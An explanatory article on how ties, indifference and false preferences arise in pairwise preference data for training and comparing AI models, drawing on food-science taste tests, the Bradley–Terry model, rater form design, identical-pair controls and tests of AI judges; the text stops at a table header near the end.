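# Ties, indifference and small rater panels in pairwise preference data for AI

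## What a tie can mean in preference data

Preference data record people's choices between the outputs of AI systems. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers rely on these choices because much of what makes an answer good, such as its tone or level of detail, is hard to write down as a rule. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Often, though, the rater finds neither answer better. Some collection forms let raters say so, while others require them to pick a winner. A tie is a recorded answer of no preference, whatever the reason, and the reasons vary considerably.

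### The record and its uses

A pairwise comparison is one rater's judgment of two outputs for the same prompt. The rater may be a person or an AI model, called an AI judge. A panel is the set of raters whose judgments a developer or researcher combines. A complete record of a comparison includes the prompt, the two outputs, the rater's identity and the answer.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the MultiPref dataset. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One reply lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. A rater can record a tie or cast a decisive vote by choosing either reply.

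Public datasets do not always include individual raters' answers. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets originally included only one combined answer per pair, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual answers with help from the datasets' creators. Without the individual answers, nobody can check whether a combined tie came from raters who agreed.

The records are used to train models and to compare them. For training, a developer fits a reward model to them, which gives any output a numerical score, and then adjusts a language model so that its outputs score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's book. For comparison, LMArena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, shows visitors responses from two AI models, lets them vote, and combines the votes into a leaderboard. Companies run similar contests in private before they replace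 one version of a product with another.

A tie used in training gives information about two particular texts, but when models are compared, ties are counted in a total, and most people who read that total will never see the texts.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, which may be any number, this becomes

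P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning. The chance rises to about 73 percent if A's score is 1 higher and about 88 percent if it is 2 higher.

To train a reward model, a developer calls the preferred output "chosen" and the other one "rejected", and looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

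loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected output scores 2 points higher.

None of this allows for a tie. The chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A always add up to 1, so a third answer gets probability zero. Equal scores predict that raters will pick A half the time and B half the time, not that they will decline to choose. The loss also requires one output to be labeled as chosen. A developer can delete a tied pair, but then the reward model gets no evidence that the two outputs were about equally good. The developer can instead pick a winner by coin toss, but then the training step pushes two equal scores apart, and only many similar pairs with opposite tosses will push them back together.

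The basic Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. In his review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) acknowledges that the basic experiment "forces decision" on the respondent. The omission dates back to the first version of the model, which Bradley credits to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929 for chess, where draws are common. Later extensions give ties their own probability, but reward modelling mostly adopted the version without them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) traces the two-option form that many human labelers see back to the model's assumption that there are no ties.

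Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the same chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. It replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry loss with a measure of how much more probable the output has become than under the starting model. The loss is otherwise unchanged, so basic DPO cannot represent a tie either.

### Five reasons for the same answer

Raters often record ties when they can. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, found that 29.4 percent of the records in a public release of Chatbot Arena conversations were ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a lower figure for the same site, 11.4 percent, but this is the median across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes per pair, not a share of all records. Among closely matched models, the median rose to 21.1 percent. Ties are therefore more common where the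 models are hard to separate, rather than spread evenly over the data as careless clicks would be, though this doesn't show why any particular rater recorded one.

A tie may mean that the rater could not tell the outputs apart. Lambert reproduces two replies that ChatGPT once offered side by side, so close in content that a choice between them would have been mostly noise. But a rater can also miss an important difference. Suppose two models summarise a forty-page lease, and the summaries match except that one gives the wrong date for the end of the notice period. A rater who skims them will record a tie, which a lawyer who checks the date would not do.

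A tie can also mean that the rater is indifferent, seeing the difference between two outputs but preferring neither. Liu and colleagues quote a likely example from a dataset that Anthropic published. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One output asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Ten reward models trained on that dataset scored the two replies almost equally, with an average difference of 0.0027 points. This suggests indifference but doesn't prove it, because the average would also be near zero if half the public firmly preferred one reply and half the other.

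Direct evidence from food research shows that "no preference" can mean either that people perceived no difference or that they perceived one and didn't care about it. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers compare two versions of a chip and two of a fruit drink. Some people who could tell the versions apart answered "no preference", and so did some who could not.

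A tie can also mean that both outputs are good or that both are bad. Take the prompt "What is three times nine, minus seven?" A rater may well call it a tie if one model answers 34 and the other answers 2, and may also call it a tie if both correctly answer 20. A developer would want to keep only the correct pair. LMArena tells its voters that they may find two responses to be a tie or find that neither is up to their standards, which at least acknowledges that these are separate opinions. A decisive vote has a similar limitation, because the chosen output may be better than the other and still be wrong. Food researchers deal with this by asking a further question, since a taster can dislike two samples and still prefer one of them. In *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize*, panellists also rated each dish on a five-point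 scale of faces.

A tie can also mean that the rater cannot compare the two outputs. For example, a user might ask how to persuade an elderly father to stop driving. One output gives a complete plan, including the paperwork and the bus routes, but its tone is impersonal. The other is kind and explains what to say first, but leaves out half the steps. A rater may care a great deal about both completeness and kindness and have no rate at which to trade one for the other. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

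*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the small improvement test, the usual way to distinguish incommensurability from equality. A rater might have no preference between a complete plan and a kind reply. If the two are exactly equal, then slightly improving the plan, for instance by correcting a misspelled street name, must make it better than the reply. If the rater prefers the corrected plan to the original but still has no preference between it and the reply, the original two were not equal. Ordinary preference records don't include this second round of comparisons. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would solve the problem, because respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, and few people have had reason to learn the distinction.

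*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses "incomparability" more broadly, for any case in which neither option is clearly preferred. It attributes such answers either to a conflict between objectives or to a defect in the judgment, such as missing data, an ambiguous request or an irrational expert, and notes that practical methods discard the samples without determining the cause. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment procedure flawed from the start because the people who supply preference data must generally state a preference. That criticism fits forced-choice datasets, which have no tie option, better than it fits Chatbot Arena or MultiPref. Even in those two, however, raters must use the same label for outputs they cannot compare and outputs they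 find equal.

The last possibility is a split preference, a near-even total from raters who hold firm but opposite views. If four people judge the necklace replies, and two want the long list of factors while two find it tiresome, a program that combines their votes records a tie. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and Zhang and colleagues classed about 39 percent of the pairs as diverging, which means that raters disagreed about the better output and at least one of them held more than a slight preference. The share in HelpSteer2 was 24 percent. Not all of these pairs end in a tie when the votes are combined, so the figures do not estimate how many ties are splits, but they make it risky to assume that raters whose votes tie have no strong preferences. When the researchers read samples of the disagreements, they found that reply length played a part in 38 percent of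 the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and people can differ about length without either side being mistaken.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes an early example of this effect, which Bradley repeats in the 1982 review. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. With the first judge, pork from one diet won only 1 of its 10 comparisons. With the second, it won 7 of 10, more than pork from either of the other diets. When the two judges' results are pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which makes the three roasts look about equally good. Bradley's analysis attributed most of the variation to disagreement between the judges.

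### Why food scientists met the problem first

Bradley came to paired comparisons through food tasting, where ties and near-ties are common. A manufacturer takes some salt out of a soup or changes the packaging, and hopes that customers will not mind. Retailers interviewed for *Reformulation as an Integrated Approach of Four Disciplines* wanted altered bakery and meat products to score at least as well as the regular ones. Some tasters may not notice such small changes at all. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953), Bradley complained that the absence of a difference is confounded with the absence of "taste acuity on the part of the judges". In *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (2024), 942 consumers took part in 15 tastings of vegetables from different farming methods, and only 10 of the tastings produced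 statistically significant evidence that anyone could tell the two samples apart. A soup manufacturer still has to choose which version to sell, and Bradley wrote that in consumer testing the decision rests on preferences alone, which in practice means a count of votes. But the manufacturer cannot simply trust the votes of people who state a preference. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, notes that a sizable share of people report a preference even between identical samples.

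### A running example

An AI developer is in much the same position when a new model differs only a little from the old one. Suppose the developer collects 200 pairwise comparisons between outputs of model A and outputs of model B, with a tie option, and gets these counts:

| Answer | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 84 | 42% |
| Tie | 60 | 30% |
| B is better | 56 | 28% |

The numbers are invented, but the share of ties is close to the 29.4 percent in the Chatbot Arena release. A leads by 28 votes, winning 42 percent of all comparisons, or 60 percent if ties are excluded.

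Before deciding whether to switch to A, it would help the developer to know what the 60 ties meant. The raters may have been unable to perceive any difference between the models. The ties may also have been concentrated on easy prompts that any model can answer, in which case the mix of prompts decided the result as much as the models did. Different buttons on the screen might have produced fewer ties, but we don't know where those votes would have gone. Some of the 140 decisive votes may have come from raters who would have named a winner even between two copies of the same output. The table also doesn't show whether 200 raters gave one judgment each or ten raters gave twenty, or whether the 84 and the 56 votes came from two camps that would vote the same way again. If the developer also wants to train a reward model on these records, they will need to decide what it should learn from the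 60 pairs that have no winner.

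## Choosing which answers raters may give

The running example has 60 ties because the developer gave raters a tie button. Without it, the raters would have returned 200 votes for A or B, and no later analysis could have identified the 60 that would have been ties. A developer who collects detailed answers can always merge them later, which favours offering more options. However, adding an option also changes how often raters pick the others.

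### Forced choice

Forced choice offers two answers, A and B. *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), a technical standard from ASTM International, sets out the procedure for consumer products. A respondent who has no preference should pick one of the samples at random and can mention the lack of preference in the comments. The count therefore includes random choices by design, and a rater who saw no difference leaves the same record as one who could not weigh tone against completeness.

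Developers sometimes give AI judges the same two options. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that gives a model a Reddit question with two answers and instructs it to output 1 or 2 for the answer readers are more likely to upvote. The model has to choose even if it rates both answers as equally likely to win, but the developer can save the probabilities it assigns to the two digits and look for pairs of answers where those probabilities are close.

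Some tasks need a winner. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations with a model. At each turn, they saw two responses and had to choose one to continue with, because the conversation could not continue from a tie.

Ranking is similar to forced choice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked outputs. A ranking of four outputs compares six pairs at once, but it can record a tie only if raters may give two outputs the same rank.

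### Ties, "can't tell" and "both bad"

A single tie button records how many ties raters gave but not why they gave them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on contractors' comparisons of video clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. Contractors judging a pendulum that should point upwards were told to expect many ties when it had fallen and many "can't tells" when it was off the side of the screen. A single button would have recorded both situations identically, though only the fallen pendulums give any evidence that two clips are equally good.

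Raters can still choose "can't tell" for different reasons. A contractor might click it because they are confused about the game, or because one clip is better in one way and worse in another. Christiano and colleagues resolved some of these conflicts in their instructions. One robot had to move to the right, and if two clips were roughly equal on that, raters were to compare the height of the robot's centre. A tie-break rule like this turns ties into decisive votes with a known meaning, provided that the developer does care about height.

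For OpenAI's WebGPT, a model trained to answer questions with the help of a web browser, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) gave contractors a longer list of criteria to consider, in rough order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. The contractors also compared the answers on several of these points separately before giving an overall verdict. If the overall verdict is a tie, separate ratings can show whether the answers were equally good on every point or each better on different ones. Training the reward model to predict some of this extra information as well, however, did not significantly improve its accuracy.

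LMArena has a "both bad" button, which separates ties between two useless answers from other ties. But a voter who prefers one of two bad answers will click A or B, and the record will look like any other win. These votes therefore don't measure whether the winning answer was any good. Food researchers call that measure acceptance, and an ASTM guide warns against using the term interchangeably with preference.

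Rating each output on its own closes that gap. A simplified version of Nakano and colleagues' form included an absolute scale for cases where a contractor saw only one answer. It ran from "very bad" to "very good", and "very bad" meant worse than having no answer. A developer would learn much more from a rating anchored this way than from a tie between two answers. However, the 2012 ASTM standard advises against asking anything beyond the preference question about the same samples, apart from open comments, because the first answer may bias later ones. It recommends separate tests for acceptance. An AI developer could do the same by sending some outputs, one at a time, to other raters.

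### Graded scales

On a graded scale, raters report which output they prefer and how strongly. Market researchers call this a graded paired comparison. Agresti (1992) gives a seven-point example that runs from strong preference for one treatment, through "no preference", to strong preference for the other. A midpoint is so common in market research that *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons* (2012) assumes an odd number of points and considers only which odd number to use. Huber and Holbrook (1982) stress the drawback that the method needs many comparisons, which take respondents time and effort.

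WebGPT's scale had five points: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". Such a scale separates a slight preference from none, whereas with a tie button each rater decides how slight a preference counts as a tie. However, its midpoint is no more informative than a tie button, and one rater's "better" may be another's "much better". Nakano and colleagues merged "better" and "much better" before training. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead replaced the three answers left, right and equal with any value between 0 and 1, so that a rater could indicate how much better one clip was.

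A designer can also leave out the midpoint or discard the answers near it. Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers kept only comparisons in which the preference was stronger than the weakest option. This removes most of the arbitrary picks that a forced choice produces, but also some real, slight preferences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta similarly trained its Llama 3 models on pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses.

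| Collection | Answers on offer | What happened to answers near the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Left, right, tie, can't tell | Ties became half a vote for each clip; "can't tell" was dropped |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Five grades with "Equally good" in the middle | Ties became half a vote for each answer |
| Anthropic, 2022 | A choice with a strength of preference | Weakest grade dropped, all others given equal weight |
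| Llama 3, 2024 | Graded preference | Similar pairs dropped before preference training |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Graded preference or a tie | Combined into one answer per pair; individual answers released later |
| LMArena, current | A, B, tie, neither good enough | Combined with the other votes into a leaderboard |

Most of these collections contain more information than their developers used. One rater's answer is not enough to identify a split preference in any of these formats.

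### How the options change the counts

The best evidence on how answer options shift the counts comes from a study of potato chips. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers paired preference tests with pairs of supposedly identical samples. When the form had one "no preference" option, about 30 percent chose it, and its position (first, second or third) made no significant difference. With two or three such options, the share rose to as much as about 60 percent. The chips had not changed, so the number of options accounted for up to about 30 percentage points of the "no preference" answers.

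The same experiments found smaller effects of culture and method. Korean consumers gave fewer "no preference" answers than Americans. The share without a preference rose when the researchers inferred preferences from separate ratings of each sample, because two samples with the same rating count as equal even if the taster would have leaned towards one of them.

The wording of instructions and questions also affects whether raters state a preference. Food researchers sometimes screen out people who state a preference between identical products, which tends to leave only 20 to 35 percent of the sample. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that 80 to 90 percent remained with unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the pressure to name a winner.

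The sizes of these effects may not carry over from chips to chatbot answers, but the number of buttons likely also affects people who compare texts. A site that offers both "tie" and "both bad" will probably collect more answers without a winner than a site with a single tie button, even if the visitors and models are the same. A developer who compares tie rates across datasets should first check which answers each form allowed.

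### The case for forcing a choice

If the tie rate depends so much on the form, a designer may prefer not to allow ties. The most recent edition of the food standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), still permits both forced choice and a "no preference" option. One reason to use forced choice is convenience, because the analyst can check in a table whether the number of votes is significant. With a "no preference" option, someone has to decide what to do with those answers. According to the 2012 edition, analysts typically split them between the products in some manner. Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* describes an older compromise from a 1998 guide, in which the interviewer asked a forced-choice question but accepted "no preference" from people who volunteered it.

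The main argument for forced choice is that comparing two long answers is tiring, and a tie button lets raters stop before they have found the difference. Experience with similar options lends this some support. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to minimise "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. In WebGPT, where a comparison took about ten minutes on average, contractors could flag a question that made no sense or should not be answered, and then skip the rest of the comparison. The researchers eventually removed the flags because they felt that contractors were overusing them, even though the contractors were paid by the hour and earned nothing extra by finishing sooner.

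A tie button saves a rater little work, since clicking A is just as quick as clicking "tie". Forcing a choice therefore doesn't make careless raters read more. It only makes their careless answers look like preferences. With or without a tie option, reading times and answers to pairs with a known winner will show whether raters are skimming.

The food experiments also suggest that people are often biased against answering "no preference". *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes consumers who avoid that option. *Duo‐Trio Difference‐Preference Test with Two Replications* (Kim and Lee, 2015) develops a new test because the usual one overestimates preferences even when the form includes the option. In preliminary results from Lam and colleagues, fewer than 30 percent of consumers chose "no preference" in any type of test, although the two fruit drinks contained 7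 and 8 percent sugar. Tasters who come in once may feel that they owe the researcher an opinion. A paid labeller who has already judged hundreds of pairs that week may not, so the effort argument is more plausible for AI data than for food tests. Even then, it is a reason to watch raters more closely, which is harder without a tie button.

A better argument for forced choice is that people who would press "tie" may still have a slight preference, which a forced choice would reveal. But *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) holds that people who cannot tell two products apart choose between them by chance. The running example shows how much this disagreement matters.

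If the developer had forced a choice and the 60 ties had become coin tosses, the count would average 114 to 86, and A would still lead by 28. But the tosses would make that lead vary with a standard deviation of about 8 votes, so the same opinions could easily have produced a lead of 20 or 36. The evidence for A would usually be weaker as well. If the models were equally good, chance alone would typically give one of them a lead of about 12 in 140 decisive votes, and A's lead is 2.4 times that. With 200 votes, the typical chance lead is about 14, and 28 is only 2.0 times that.

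Now suppose the 60 do lean towards A. If at least 33 of them (55 percent) pick A, which seems plausible, the forced count is stronger evidence than the count with ties. But 60 coin tosses would also give A at least 33 votes about a quarter of the time, and someone who sees only the forced total can't separate the 60 from the rest.

A form can combine the two formats by keeping the tie button and asking anyone who presses it which output they would pick if they had to. The developer then has the tie and the guess in separate columns, and can check whether the guesses show a consistent preference across many pairs. This is more informative than having the analyst split the ties. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham advise keeping three categories rather than splitting ties evenly, because they feel uncomfortable "giving a consumer a response that we make up". Under forced choice, consumers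 who have no preference must make up a response themselves.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that pressure to choose makes people contradict themselves. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014) had people choose from menus drawn from five headsets, with a one-in-four chance of winning one. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now", at a small cost if they later won. Of those who had to choose, 57 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 71 percent of those who could defer. Taking one headset over another and then reversing the choice in a different menu, for instance, counted as a contradiction.

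Someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to be inconsistent, and adjusting for this shrank the gap from about 14 points to about 6. The difference came from people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. In that group, 46 percent were consistent when they had to choose and 76 percent when they could defer, while decisive people did about equally well either way. A related experiment with lotteries found few contradictions under either format and no significant difference between them. Deferring a purchase also differs from declaring a tie, since the headset buyers had to make a final choice later. Even so, the results fit the view that forced answers add noise, and suggest that the noise is concentrated among people who find the choice hard.

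Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tried a follow-up question that AI developers could copy. When people declined to choose between two headsets, the researchers asked on a second screen whether they found the two equally good, could not decide, or had another reason. This separates indifference from indecision with one extra click, but people had no strict financial incentive to answer truthfully, and the researchers left these answers out of their main analysis.

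### Which format for which purpose

On balance, the evidence favours offering a tie option by default. Chen and colleagues cite the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who argued in 1967 that a model that doesn't allow ties loses some of the information in undecided answers. A rating form without a tie option loses it too. What else the form needs depends on how the data will be used.

A developer deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one needs to offer raters A, B and a single tie option. The layout should stay the same in every round so that tie rates remain comparable. The developer should also have other raters judge some of the outputs one at a time, because a new model can win the comparison and still give unacceptable answers.

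For training data, it is better to give raters a graded scale with a labelled midpoint and a separate "can't judge" answer for prompts they aren't able to evaluate. The developer can later drop the weak preferences, as Anthropic did, or count a tie as half a vote for each response, as in WebGPT. If some raters use "can't judge" far more than others who see similar prompts, the developer can review their work before deciding to remove the option for everyone.

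In a live conversation, the user has to pick a response to continue. A short follow-up question about how strong the preference is, with "no real difference" as an option, keeps the pick from being mistaken for a firm opinion. An AI judge should be allowed to declare a tie unless the developer saves its probabilities.

Forced choice is most useful for detecting a very small difference, such as a slight change in tone between two versions of the same model, because it can show whether undecided raters lean toward one version. It then needs enough judgments for random guesses to average out. Offering a tie button and then asking raters who press it to guess would provide the same votes and also record which ones were guesses.

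## Measuring false preferences with identical pairs

A tie button lets raters report that they have no preference, but many people without a preference pick a winner anyway. In the running example, 140 of the 200 judgments were decisive votes, and the developer can't tell from the totals alone how many came from raters who really preferred one output. To find out, the developer can add some comparisons between two copies of the same item, without telling the raters, and count how many still pick one. Such a comparison is called an identical pair, or a placebo pair in food science. A decisive vote on an identical pair is a false preference.

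An identical pair has to look like any other comparison, with the same buttons and a different label on each copy, and it should be mixed in with ordinary pairs. Raters who expect a trick will look for copies instead of judging quality.

### Choosing between two cups of the same juice

In *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019), 96 American and 192 Japanese subjects judged six pairs of grapefruit juices, including three pairs of identical juices. On the identical pairs, the Americans answered "no preference" 24 percent of the time and the Japanese 9 percent. About three quarters of the American answers and nine tenths of the Japanese answers therefore stated a preference between two cups of the same juice.

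The researchers also checked whether participants tended to pick the first cup or the cup with the higher code number, since either habit might explain these false preferences. They found no clear sign of either. They suspect that their procedure may have prevented both, but still recommend balancing the positions because earlier studies found these effects.

False preferences also occur with foods other than juice. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) reports that a majority of consumers stated a preference between identical samples in tests of potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. Inferring preferences from separate liking scores reduced the number of false preferences slightly. A six-point scale that combined liking with intent to purchase reduced it most, which the researchers attribute to the scale's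 small number of categories rather than its wording. With fewer points to choose from, a taster is more likely to give both samples the same score.

Tasters may state a preference between nominally identical samples because they take the question as a hint that the samples differ and try to be helpful. They may also taste a real difference, since two chips from one bag are never exactly alike and a first sip can affect how the second tastes. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* supports the first explanation, because far fewer people than usual reported a false preference under its unusual instructions. If most false preferences came from tasting a difference, changing the instructions should have had less effect. But instructions that strong might also persuade people not to report a slight but real preference.

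### The identicality norm

If people pick winners between identical items, the baseline for judging a result should include those picks rather than assume that everyone answers "no preference". According to Christensen and colleagues, Daniel Ennis and John Ennis proposed in 2012 that each product category has its own expected split of answers for identical items, which they called an identicality norm. A norm of 35/30/35 means that 35 percent of answers favour one copy, 30 percent are "no preference" and 35 percent favour the other.

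No single norm fits every test. Earlier research had suggested a 40/20/40 split, with 20 percent ties, but Jeon and colleagues could not always confirm it in their potato chip experiments, where the share of ties also changed with the number of "no preference" options. Hasegawa and colleagues warn that using the wrong norm leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a company tests a new recipe in Japan and gets 9 percent ties. Compared with the American norm of 24 percent, that looks like strong evidence that people noticed the change, but under the Japanese norm, two cups of the old recipe would have produced the same result.

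Even a norm from the right population is only an estimate. Christensen and colleagues showed that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. Suppose a developer estimates the norm from 100 identical pairs, treats it as exact, and compares 200 ordinary judgments with it in a chi-square test. This test adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Any error in the norm then looks like a difference between the models. At the usual 5 percent level, the test would give a false positive about 37 percent of the time. With 2,000 identical pairs the rate would be about 7 percent, and with 10,000 it would be just over 5 percent.

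The remedy is to treat both sets of counts as samples. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-square tests and found two that controlled false positives at ordinary sample sizes and were also good at detecting real differences.

### Testing the running example

Suppose the developer mixes 100 identical pairs in with the 200 comparisons and decides by coin toss which copy to call A. The invented results have the same share of ties as the potato chip study:

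| Type of pair | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A against model B | 84 | 60 | 56 |
| Identical | 35 | 30 | 35 |

A chi-square test of the whole table measures how much the proportions differ between the two rows. If the rows had the same underlying proportions, we would expect the 200 comparisons to produce about 79 votes for A, 60 ties and 61 votes for B. The statistic is about 1.9 (p ≈ 0.39), so chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 39 percent of the time. This test gives the developer no good evidence that the models differ.

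A sign test ignores the ties and the identical pairs and compares the 84–56 split with what 140 coin tosses would give, which yields a p-value of about 0.02. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) uses the same reasoning to test whether one language model beats another. Once the number of ties is known, the wins follow a binomial distribution, so the test keeps its stated false positive rate even though the number of ties varies.

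The two results differ so much because the chi-square test uses the 70 decisive votes on identical pairs to estimate how raters split between two copies, which the developer already knows. A coin toss decided which copy was called A, so the split must average 50 to 50, even if every rater always picked the output on the left. The control happened to come out at 35 to 35, but 70 votes are too few to rule out a true split of 60 to 40, and the chi-square test allows for that uncertainty. It also uses some of its power to check whether the tie rates differ. Even with an unlimited number of identical pairs, the p-value would fall only to about 0.06.

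If the true shares were those in the first row, the sign test would detect A's lead about 60 percent of the time, and the chi-square test only about 20 percent. The sign test is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know which model is ahead, provided the judgments are independent. They may not be when ten raters give twenty judgments each.

The identical pairs still help interpret the 140 decisive votes. Raters named a winner 70 percent of the time when comparing the models, and just as often when comparing copies, so the tie rate is no evidence that they perceived a difference between the models. It would therefore be wrong to report that 70 percent of raters had a preference. A's lead of 28 votes is evidence that raters did perceive a difference. A tie rate well below the norm would have been separate evidence, and together with an even split it can point to a divided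 population.

### One model for both kinds of pair

A statistical model can use the identical pairs without having to estimate a symmetry that the design guarantees. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, fit the test pairs and the identical pairs together. In a Thurstonian model, each item produces a perception that varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, and the rater compares the two perceptions. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of a single perception, is called d′ (d-prime). A second quantity, τ, is the smallest perceived difference that a rater will report as a preference. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chances of the two decisive votes are

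P(A is better) = Φ((d′ − τ) / √2)

P(B is better) = Φ((−d′ − τ) / √2)

and the remainder is the chance of a tie. The √2 appears because a difference between two perceptions varies more than either perception alone.

For an identical pair, d′ is zero, so the model predicts an even split and τ alone sets the tie rate. A tie rate of 30 percent corresponds to a τ of about 0.55. Fitting both rows of the table gives nearly the same τ and a d′ of about 0.27, which means A seems better than B about 58 percent of the time. The p-value for the hypothesis that d′ is zero is about 0.02, the same as in the sign test. The fit also gives the developer an estimate of the size of the difference that accounts for how readily raters name a winner.

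The model assumes that raters apply the same τ to both kinds of pair. This is reasonable for orange juice but doubtful for text, because a rater who notices that two answers match word for word will probably stop comparing them and press "tie".

### Two copies, or two samples from one model

Developers can build the control for AI outputs by showing the same text twice, or by running one model twice on the same prompt and showing the two different answers.

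When both texts in a pair are identical, any vote for one over the other is a false preference, whatever the rater's taste. Identical pairs detect raters who click without reading and raters who think a tie is an unwelcome answer. They can also expose a fault in the software that collects the votes. However, the false-preference rate they produce is probably too low to apply to ordinary pairs, because raters recognise identical texts much more easily than identical drinks in a taste test. The repetition is harder to notice in longer answers, but a careful reader will still find it.

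Two samples from one model can differ, and a rater may have good reason to prefer one. A decisive vote is then not a mistake, but it can't show that one model is better than another, because both samples came from the same model. The tie rate on these pairs is therefore the better baseline for a developer comparing an old model with a new one. If raters tie on 30 percent of pairs from the old model alone, they would also tie on 30 percent of pairs between old and new if nothing had changed. The prompts and sampling settings have to match those of the main comparison, and the developer should randomize which sample gets which label.

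Pairs that raters scored equally are a poor substitute for either control. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators compared pairs of responses already scored for helpfulness, and they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal scores. The paper attributes this to a five-point scale being too coarse to capture every difference, so many of these preferences were probably real.

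Measuring a human tie rate well may take hundreds of identical pairs. With 100 pairs and a rate of 30 percent, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 pairs. A same-model baseline has the same margins.

### How often AI judges name a false winner

AI judges do much better than tasters on exact copies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that its judges always returned a tie for two identical answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in all 400.

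Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They duplicated 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a public test set, and gave each identical pair to four judges under a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt produced no false preferences, and the eighth, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt, produced two. A fifth judge made no errors on 485 further answers under either prompt. A judge that makes no errors on 102 pairs could still have a small error rate, because one with a true rate of 2.9 percent would get that result one time in twenty.

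A model that ties on identical pairs of ordinary text may still pick a winner when the answers are blank. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, tied on all 40 pairs of ordinary text that Usami and colleagues duplicated, but named a winner in all 80 comparisons of texts that were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the results gives a false-preference rate of 67 percent, although the rate was 0 percent for ordinary text and 100 percent for blanks. A developer whose system sometimes returns an empty answer should test that case separately.

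The good results on identical pairs do not hold when two texts have the same substance but different wording. Usami and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that met the same checklist items in different words. Zhao and colleagues took pairs with the same content and added citations to one answer.

| Judge | Winner named between exact copies | Winner named between equivalent texts | How the equivalent texts differed |
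|---|---|---|---|
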